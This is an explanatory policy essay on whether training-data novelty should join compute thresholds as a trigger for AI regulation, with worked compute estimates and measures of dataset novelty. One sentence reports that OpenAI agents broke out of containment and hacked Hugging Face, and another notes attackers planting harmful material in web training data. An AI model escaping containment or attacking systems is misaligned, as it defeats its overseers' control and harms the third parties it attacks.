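# Training data novelty as a regulatory trigger alongside compute

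## How compute triggers work, and what they miss

Most laws aimed at the most capable AI models identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer that uses more than a stated number of operations to train a model takes on extra legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. A trigger is a condition that brings extra duties once a model or developer meets it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted compute triggers.

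Training compute measures how much computation went into training a model, but not what data the model learned from. A trigger could instead be based on data novelty, meaning how far a training dataset differs in source, type or content from a stated reference corpus, such as the developer's previous training set. For example, a law might require a developer to notify a regulator before it first trains a general-purpose model on DNA sequences, however much compute the training uses. The case for such a rule depends on what compute triggers already do well and where they fail.

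### Training, and how to count it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Before training, developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The average error on text held back from training is the pretraining loss. This loss falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities also rise with compute, but less predictably, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal.

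In post-training, which comes next, the developer uses smaller, more targeted datasets, such as example answers written by people. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the successful attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

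Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions. It is the total number of operations performed during training, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, about a thousand of these chips would take a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because real training runs fall short of the rated speed.

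For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much again, which is 4. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those N counts only the parameters in use.)

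Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly under the European threshold of 10^25. Two trillion more tokens would raise the estimate to 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold. The formula includes only the quantity of data, so the result is the same whether the added tokens are more web pages of the kind already in the training set or the first laboratory protocols included in it.

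### The lines now in law

The United States had the first compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the threshold remained in use. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) recounts that no model on the market had reached 10^26 when the Biden administration chose it, and that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

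The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. A provider can challenge the presumption by trying to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Under the Act's recitals, the compute that counts includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces) as well as pretraining.

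California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, and applies its strictest duties only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both due to take effect at the start of 2027, use the same definition. New York's original text also covered some models based on how their developers made them, but amendments in March 2026 brought it into line with California's.

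Crossing the threshold in these states mostly triggers disclosure requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, while Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as intended to gather evidence. Companies design and disclose their own risk practices, and public bodies check the claims.

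A trigger determines only who a law covers. The law's duties can have their own thresholds, which a better trigger would not change. For example, when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

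### What a trigger has to do

Why count operations at all, when the worry is about what a model can do? Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence, and their reasons double as tests for any rival:

- **It tracks risk.** More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capable models can do more damage through misuse or failure.
- **It is easy to measure.** Calculating compute is fairly simple and cheap.
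- **It is known early.** A developer can estimate compute before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists.
- **Outsiders can check it.** A company that rents out chips can confirm how much a customer used without learning the customer's secrets.

They add that a compute trigger is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model, and that compute tracks cost, so the burden falls on well-funded firms.

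Supporters of compute triggers call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for large-scale harm, and they would use it only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Direct evaluations of capability would be more accurate, but a regulator cannot run them on a model that does not exist yet. So the standard for a competing trigger is fairly modest. It has to sort models usefully, early and at low cost, and leave the final judgement to later tests.

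Data novelty meets that standard only in part. A developer knows at least part of its data plan before training, which helps with early notice. Measuring novelty requires choosing a reference corpus and defining difference, which is less straightforward than counting operations. Outside checking looks harder still, because a chip provider's usage records do not show what is in the customer's files. Novelty also does not track cost, since a university laboratory can assemble a very unusual dataset for little money. Its value as a sign of risk might outweigh these weaknesses if new data brings dangerous abilities that cannot be predicted from the compute count.

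### Capable models under the line

That possibility matters more now than when legislators chose these numbers. In his December 2026 article, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

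The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. These models therefore stay below 10^26 whether a law counts pretraining alone or both stages. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 and that several of its Opus models used less. One model above the line is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law defines a frontier model by that model's own compute, so a state-of-the-art Claude model can fall outside the category.

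In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that later models would be much bigger (reported in Willison, 2025). Nearly two years later, most of its new releases were still below 10^26 FLOP.

This is partly because developers get more from each operation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. The law journal article cites earlier research that estimated the gain at a doubling every nine months, or about two and a half times a year. Even at threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years. Heim and Koessler expected thresholds to erode this way, but gradually enough for regulators to adjust. At the faster rates, a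 threshold could be out of date within a year of its passage.

The term "algorithmic progress" is also misleading, as Epoch AI points out, because the usual measurements include gains from better data. If a developer replaces bad text with good text and the model then reaches the old performance with half the compute, the saving is counted as an algorithmic improvement. We therefore can't tell from Kaplan's remark how much of Anthropic's progress came from data. A large share would make data one of the main things that compute triggers miss, while a small one would mean that a data trigger was aimed at the wrong cause.

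Post-training is another part of what compute triggers miss. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, since fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. That was reasonable in 2024. Reasoning training is a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. By October 2025, Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

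Their main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that they believe OpenAI built from it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. The additional training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though OpenAI has not published the figure. Some of the gain also comes from o1 spending longer on each answer, which training compute does not include. Kaplan's data show the same pattern within Anthropic. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

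A developer can also use compute outside the model's own training run. It can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, have one model write the training text for another, or build a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI observes that legal counts often leave this work out. After release, tools such as web search and coding environments raise performance without further training. Compute can still serve as a filter, and Epoch AI still expects frontier capabilities to appear mostly where compute spending is highest. But a model's own operation count covers a shrinking share of what made it capable.

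### The dispute over 10^25

The obvious fix is to lower the compute threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic published a policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, describes its two conditions. A company must have trained a model above the threshold, and it must either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to the article, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet both.

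The framework became the model for a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress and that leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates attacked the bill for making a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised a revision. The advocates objected to the narrow conditions for government action. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) describes these conditions as a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

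David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the compute threshold itself in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, so the rule would reach developers of much weaker systems. He added that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

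Kaplan's disclosure came four days later and weakens the first half of this argument. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold, and a cutoff near 10^27 would miss nearly all of them. The worry about smaller firms holds up better. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The framework's revenue and spending conditions would exempt many of the companies that build them, at least until those companies grew, but would also exempt a small firm that builds something dangerous. How well the conditions address Sacks's concern depends on whether the final bill keeps them and whether the dollar amounts rise over time.

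Moving the higher threshold does not solve the problem. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it exempts more models that reach high capability with little compute, while lowering it covers more ordinary models, so no single number can fix both errors. The Center for Data Innovation would have a federal body define the frontier by capability and update the definition regularly, but nobody can test a model before it exists.

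A second criterion could in principle help with both problems if it could be known before training and measured something other than scale. Data is a natural candidate, but developers change their data with almost every model, so a rule triggered by any change would cover nearly all of them. The question is whether adding a data criterion would catch models that a compute threshold misses without catching too many others.

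## Data criteria already in laws and proposals

For almost fifteen months, the United States had a rule that combined data and compute criteria. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Biological sequences are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. Both thresholds ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

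### The biological-sequence clause

The duties were the same at both thresholds. A company had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the finished model and how it protected the model from theft. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously, including any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, and the order included no reasoning for either.

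At first the clause covered very few models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* surveyed nearly a hundred and found one above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. But more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold, and training compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, many of their successors would have crossed the threshold within a year or so.

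ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, crossed the threshold in 2024. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP but attribute that figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. This cannot be right, because one pass through the 771 billion tokens they cite would take a model of that size only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, if that version made slightly more than two passes through the data. The difference matters because the smallest version, the one researchers can freely download, was well below the threshold.

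Evo 2 arrived a month after the revocation. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 as a model of DNA from across the tree of life. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the single letters of DNA, each of which is one token. The standard estimate gives:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

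This is 22 times the biological threshold and about a forty-fifth of the general one, so only the clause would have covered it. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to 1.0 × 10^23, which is so close to the biological threshold that rounding in the parameter count could determine whether the clause would have covered it.

The 100-billion-parameter text model from the earlier example takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times as much compute as Evo 2. Even if its training data included many biology papers, the clause would not have applied, because a paper about a virus is text, not sequence data. The two models could also contribute to misuse in different ways. Evo 2 can propose new DNA but cannot explain a laboratory procedure, while the text model can explain procedures but was trained on little sequence data. The order set a low threshold for the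 ability to propose DNA and left the ability to explain procedures to the general threshold.

### The trouble with "primarily"

Some models learn from both text and biological data. Galactica-120B, Meta's language model for science, used more than 10^23 FLOP, and its training data included large protein and gene databases. Most of the data was text, so Epoch AI concludes that the clause probably did not cover it.

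| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Mostly biological sequences? | Above its threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^23 | Yes | Borderline |
| Galactica-120B | Over 10^23 | No | Probably not |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Text model in the example above | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |

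The gap could be much wider than in Galactica's case. According to Epoch AI, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens of data. The main databases hold roughly seven billion protein sequences, which would fill about a fifth of that training set at 300 amino acids per protein and one token per amino acid. A model could therefore be trained on all of them without its data being "primarily" biological. Epoch AI thinks such a model might match or exceed smaller, purely biological models that did have to report, though it did not test this.

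The order also left the unit of measurement open. If "primarily" means more than half of the tokens, whether a model is covered depends on how the developer splits the data into tokens. Evo 2 treats each nucleotide as a token. A developer who grouped nucleotides in sixes, as some DNA models do, would have one-sixth as many DNA tokens for the same DNA. Which stage of training counts is also unclear. Epoch AI's survey includes a version of Meta's Llama model that other researchers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins, although nearly all of its training was on ordinary text.

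Deliberate dilution takes more extra compute for some developers than for others. To bring DNA below half of Evo 2's training data, the Arc Institute would have had to add more than 9.3 trillion tokens of other material, doubling the compute to about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A company already planning to train a large text model could add the DNA with much less extra compute. The clause therefore bound specialised laboratories more tightly than the large AI companies, which have more compute to apply to the same sequences.

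### Designation under the EU AI Act

European law makes data a factor that officials consider rather than setting a threshold for it. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists what the Commission must take into account, including "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". The other criteria are parameters, training compute, input and output modalities (for example, biological sequences), benchmark results, reach among businesses and the number of registered users.

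Tokens measure only the size of a dataset, and the annex has no measure of quality. It sets no cutoff for size or quality and no weights for combining the criteria. It also includes no comparison with the data used to train earlier models, so its data criterion does not cover novelty.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), designation is far from automatic. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can start designation on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

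A developer therefore cannot calculate in advance whether its data will lead to designation. It also has no duty to notify the Commission of unusual data, because only compute thresholds currently create one. The Commission would have to learn of a low-compute model with a worrying dataset another way, perhaps from the panel or the public training data summary that the Act requires. Under the guidelines, a provider should give details of its data mainly when it wants to escape the rules. A provider above 10^25 FLOP that argues its model is not among the most capable should describe its data curation and the number of training examples.

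There is no public sign so far that the Commission has designated any model under Annex XIII, on data or any other grounds. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect only on August 2, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). ChatGPT's designation later that month came under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on large online services (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

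Annex XIII also applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, and few biological models are likely to qualify under the guidelines. The usual criteria are that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission reasons that no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Evo 2 meets the compute criterion but not the modality criterion. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 is outside the rules for the same reason, even though the annex mentions biological sequences. A model that works only with biological data therefore probably has no threshold in Europe, whereas the American order made the threshold for biological data a thousand times lower.

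Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include a wide range of tasks within one science. This would need no new law, because the guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions. They also suggest that legislators could let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The legal gap is well documented, but the evidence that it is dangerous is weaker. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they acknowledge that they relied on its documentation, not on experiments. Their remedies also depend partly on the mistaken compute figure. If the Commission dropped only the language test, the downloadable version of ESM3 would still fall short of 10^23 FLOP.

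### Counting synthetic data as compute

EU law automatically accounts for one kind of data, because the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards training compute. The guidelines apply this to synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

Generating synthetic data can account for most of the counted compute. Suppose a developer wants a trillion synthetic tokens to train a model with 20 billion parameters, and keeps one in ten of the tokens generated by a model with 100 billion parameters. Generating the required ten trillion tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the smaller model on the selected trillion takes 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the data therefore accounts for about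 94% of the counted compute.

Providers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since they may be unable to tell it from other public data. If the trillion tokens in the example were public, the total would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, although the model and its data would be identical. Providers can also leave out the compute that trained the teacher model in distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger model's outputs. The rule therefore measures the compute used to produce private data, and only loosely what a model gains from that data. A small set of outputs from a very strong teacher adds almost nothing to the count, even if the student gains a lot from it.

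### Sorting models by what they can do

The Commission has also looked at leaving inputs out of the definition of a general-purpose model. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes testing models to decide which are general-purpose. It grades thousands of questions by how much each demands of four abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning of concepts, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model's score for an ability is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. A regulator could then average the scores and set a cutoff.

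Their results suggest that parameter count can be a poor guide to whether a model is general-purpose. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, averages 3.73. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages 3.68, and a 14-billion-parameter one averages 4.13. At a cutoff of 4.0, which the study considers a sensible middle setting, the 14-billion model would count as general-purpose but the far larger Llama would not. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs probably explains much of this result. However, the distilled models also started from a different base model and write out long reasoning before they answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

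Such tests would come too late for early warning and would also miss the biological models. The protocol first excludes any model that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, which would rule out Evo 2. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises the same problem with general benchmarks: systems trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in some areas despite poor overall scores.

The Joint Research Centre (2025) says the six studies it commissioned, including this one, informed the Commission's guidelines. The other five cover training compute, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and model reach. Annex XIII lists both reach and dataset quality as criteria, but only reach has its own study, which may help explain why the dataset quality criterion still has no assessment method.

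### Can small models with the right data match large ones?

In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) call for regulators to give data a much larger role. They argue that parameter counts and compute are poor guides to risk, because a small model with sufficiently specific data can do what a large one does. They support this with four comparisons of published models and methods.

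Gupta and colleagues compare two models on RefCOCO, a benchmark that scores how much a model's outline of an object in a photograph overlaps the correct one. UniLSeg scores 81.7 with 170 million parameters, and Google's PaliGemma scores 73.4 with 3 billion. But UniLSeg specializes in this kind of task while PaliGemma is a general-purpose model, so they differ in design and purpose as well as data. Gupta and colleagues also plot the scores of open language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and find that larger models do not always do better. These models differ in age and training method as well as data.

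The remaining two comparisons use the same benchmark dataset, ImageNet, throughout, so the gains come from something other than new data. Pixelfly, a method that trains networks with most of their connections removed, uses far fewer parameters and operations to label images without losing accuracy. In under a year, other researchers raised accuracy on the same task from 81.8% to 84.4% while cutting the operations from 17.6 billion to 10.2 billion. Those figures count the operations needed to label one image rather than to train the model, so they have little bearing on a threshold based on training compute.

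The claim requires a comparison that changes only the data and holds the model and compute fixed, and none of the four does this. They are better evidence that compute thresholds become outdated than that data should replace them. The direct evidence on data comes from work that Gupta and colleagues cite. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned to answer questions from supplied documents outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had been well ahead before the fine-tuning. This supports a narrower claim, that the right data can make a small model better than a large one at the task the data covers. That may be enough for a regulator worried about one dangerous skill.

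They also give a reason to look for unusual data. Models memorise outliers and duplicated items more readily than typical ones, so a small amount of hazardous material can still affect a model trained on a huge dataset. A rule based on the share of such material, like the "primarily" test, could therefore miss a risk that comes from a few documents. However, they count anything a model processes as data, including documents that users supply after release, which no trigger tied to training could cover.

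They themselves propose filtering datasets, documenting them and applying existing laws on sensitive data. They also sketch a test, then still under development, to find when a model gains more from better data than from more parameters. They do not propose a numerical trigger.

### Reporting datasets and checking buyers

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) comes closer to a working rule. Above a threshold, developers and data vendors would have to disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor or other outside evaluator. The disclosure would cover the size, sources and composition of the data, how the developer filtered it, and any significant changes in the developer's data practices. Reporting those changes is close to reporting novelty, though the paper does not define a significant change.

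To spare small companies, the proposal would start by requiring reports from developers whose training spending exceeds a set amount, regardless of their data. This approach follows California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would give regulators much more information about the largest models, but would probably miss a cheap model trained on an unusual dataset, which is the case a data trigger is supposed to catch.

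In another of their five main proposals, which borrows from banking, Hausenloy and colleagues would have data vendors verify the identity of customers who buy large quantities or certain types of data, keep records of the sales and disclose the buyers to the government. They also recommend hidden markers that reveal unauthorised use of data, compulsory filtering of harmful material, and tighter security for datasets. They argue that regulators have natural points of control because good data is scarce, and they cite estimates that developers could exhaust suitable public data between 2026 and 2032.

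Data is harder to govern than chips because any number of developers can use the same dataset at once, and copying it costs almost nothing. Once a dataset is online, its owner can do little to stop others from using it. A developer can encrypt a dataset or hide it on a hard drive, whereas a large training run needs a data center full of specialised hardware. Attackers can also plant harmful material on public web pages that developers collect for training. Developers can generate synthetic data privately, without buying anything, which makes governance harder still.

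Customer checks would be least useful for biological sequence data, the kind that the American order singled out. Most of the protein sequences in Epoch AI's survey are in public databases, several of which xTrimoPGLM-100B's developers used. When data can be downloaded for free, there is no vendor to check who is getting it. Reporting by developers would cover downloads as well as purchases, but an auditor would still need a way to find data that a developer had not reported.

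## Measuring how new a dataset is

Novelty is relative to a reference corpus, and the choice of corpus can reverse the result. If a developer that has trained only on ordinary text adds the DNA sequences in public databases, all of the sequences are new relative to its previous training set but not relative to publicly available data. Whether they are new to the industry depends on what the developer's rivals have trained on, which is usually secret.

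### Choosing the reference corpus

A regulator could compare a new dataset with the developer's last training set, which only the developer holds. This comparison suits the question of whether the next model will learn something the last one could not. But a company would trigger the rule by adopting data its rivals had already used, while one that had already trained on hazardous data could do so again without triggering it. All the data for a company's first model would count as new.

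Anyone can get a copy of much of the public web from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive with about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of web text searchable in 50 days on one server. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 server-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 servers. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text, so a regulator could afford to keep one. However, in a comparison against this index, private archives, licensed books and unpublished synthetic data would count as new, even if every large developer had used them for years.

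The third candidate is everything that any leading model has learned from. It fits best if the worry is an ability that no model yet has, but nobody holds such a corpus. Secrecy about training data already limits research on novelty. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), which examines creativity in model-written text, restricts its main study to models with known training data, because only these allow accurate counts of new phrases. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) uses the Pile, an open text collection, as its reference, but treats the choice of reference as adjustable. A law would have to specify a corpus and a date.

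### Overlap

The simplest measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters:

novelty = n-grams absent from the reference corpus ÷ all n-grams in the new data

Xu and colleagues use the reverse of this measure to find test questions that have leaked onto the web. They take a 50-character string starting at each word of a question and check how many of these strings appear in the corpus. They label a question clean if fewer than 20% appear and dirty if at least 80% do. A regulator could run the same check on a sample of a new dataset.

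To compare individual documents, developers often use Jaccard similarity, which divides the n-grams that two documents share by all the distinct n-grams in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Two documents with 100 distinct n-grams each, 60 of them shared, have a Jaccard similarity of 60/140, or 0.43. Computing this for billions of documents would take too long, so developers estimate it with MinHash. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same n-gram. The program applies, say, 64 hash functions to every n-gram in a document and keeps the smallest number each function produces. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches among the 64 estimates it. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives the standard error as √(J(1 − J)/k), where J is the similarity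 and k is the number of hash functions. This is about 0.06 for 64 functions and a similarity of 0.5.

MinHash also partly solves the problem of secrecy, because developers could give a regulator these short lists of numbers instead of the documents. The regulator could then pool the lists into a rough industry-wide reference corpus.

Comparing every pair of lists would still be slow. Programs therefore divide each list into b bands of r numbers and compare only documents that match on at least one whole band. A pair with similarity s has this chance of being compared:

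P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that built a corpus of pre-1918 Polish writing, used 8 bands of 8 numbers. These settings miss 23% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 1% of pairs at 0.9. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) used 14 bands of 8, which by the same formula miss about 8% of pairs at 0.8. Two regulators with different settings would therefore get different results from the same files.

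Jaccard similarity also fails when one collection is much larger than the other. If a dataset has a million n-grams and all of them appear in a reference corpus with a trillion, the similarity is one in a million, although nothing in the dataset is new. The share of the dataset's n-grams that are absent from the corpus correctly comes out as zero.

A harder problem is that both measures compare wording rather than meaning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company prepared its training data, warns that paraphrases and translations can have low Jaccard similarity to the original. In the Polish corpus, a clean transcription of a book shared few word sequences with a machine-read scan of an edition with old spelling. A rule based on overlap would therefore treat a reworded textbook as almost entirely new.

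An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures the novelty of a model's output as the smallest distance between the output's embedding and that of any training document. Comparing a new dataset with a reference corpus in the same way should catch most paraphrases. But a regulator would have to embed the whole corpus first, and the result would depend on the embedding model.

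### Surprise

A trained model can stand in for the corpus it learned from. If it predicts a new text badly, the text probably differs from its training data. The measure is the model's average loss over the N tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it)

Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens.

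A regulator would need the model but not its training data, and the calculation takes little compute. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over a sample of 100 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which one A100 processor running at its rated speed would complete in a little over an hour.

High perplexity means that a text surprises the model, which can happen because the text is new, wrong or simply unpredictable. *SynthCoder* (2025), which trains models to complete computer code, discards the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity, because the model already knows them, and the 5% with the highest, which contain more errors. Each family of models needs its own filtering, because different models give the same example different scores. *POINTS* (2024), which trains models on images and text, found that its highest-perplexity items often contained details such as computer serial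 numbers and game version numbers.

### Learnable novelty

In the extreme case of random characters drawn evenly from a set of 64, no model can reach an average loss below log 64, or about 4.2 nats per character, however long it trains. A useful measure of novelty therefore has to distinguish patterns the model has not yet learned from randomness it can never learn to predict.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, do this with two models:

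reducible holdout loss = loss of the current model − loss of a model trained on held-out data

The held-out data comes from the same source as the example but does not include it. If the current model does badly on the example and the other model does well, the current model can evidently still learn something from similar data. If both do badly, the example is probably noise. If both do well, there is little left to learn.

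The invented figures below show how the measures can disagree. The textbook paraphrases one that the current model was already trained on. Each random character counts as one token.

| New data | Tokens | New n-grams | Current model's loss | Loss after training on similar data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 1 trillion | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Random characters | 1 billion | 100% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
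| Paraphrased textbook | 200,000 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 expert solutions | 5 million | 85% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Overlap and surprise both rank the random characters as the newest data. Overlap also ranks the textbook above the expert solutions, and surprise ranks the web pages above them. Only reducible loss ranks the solutions first. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the solutions would make up just one token in three million.

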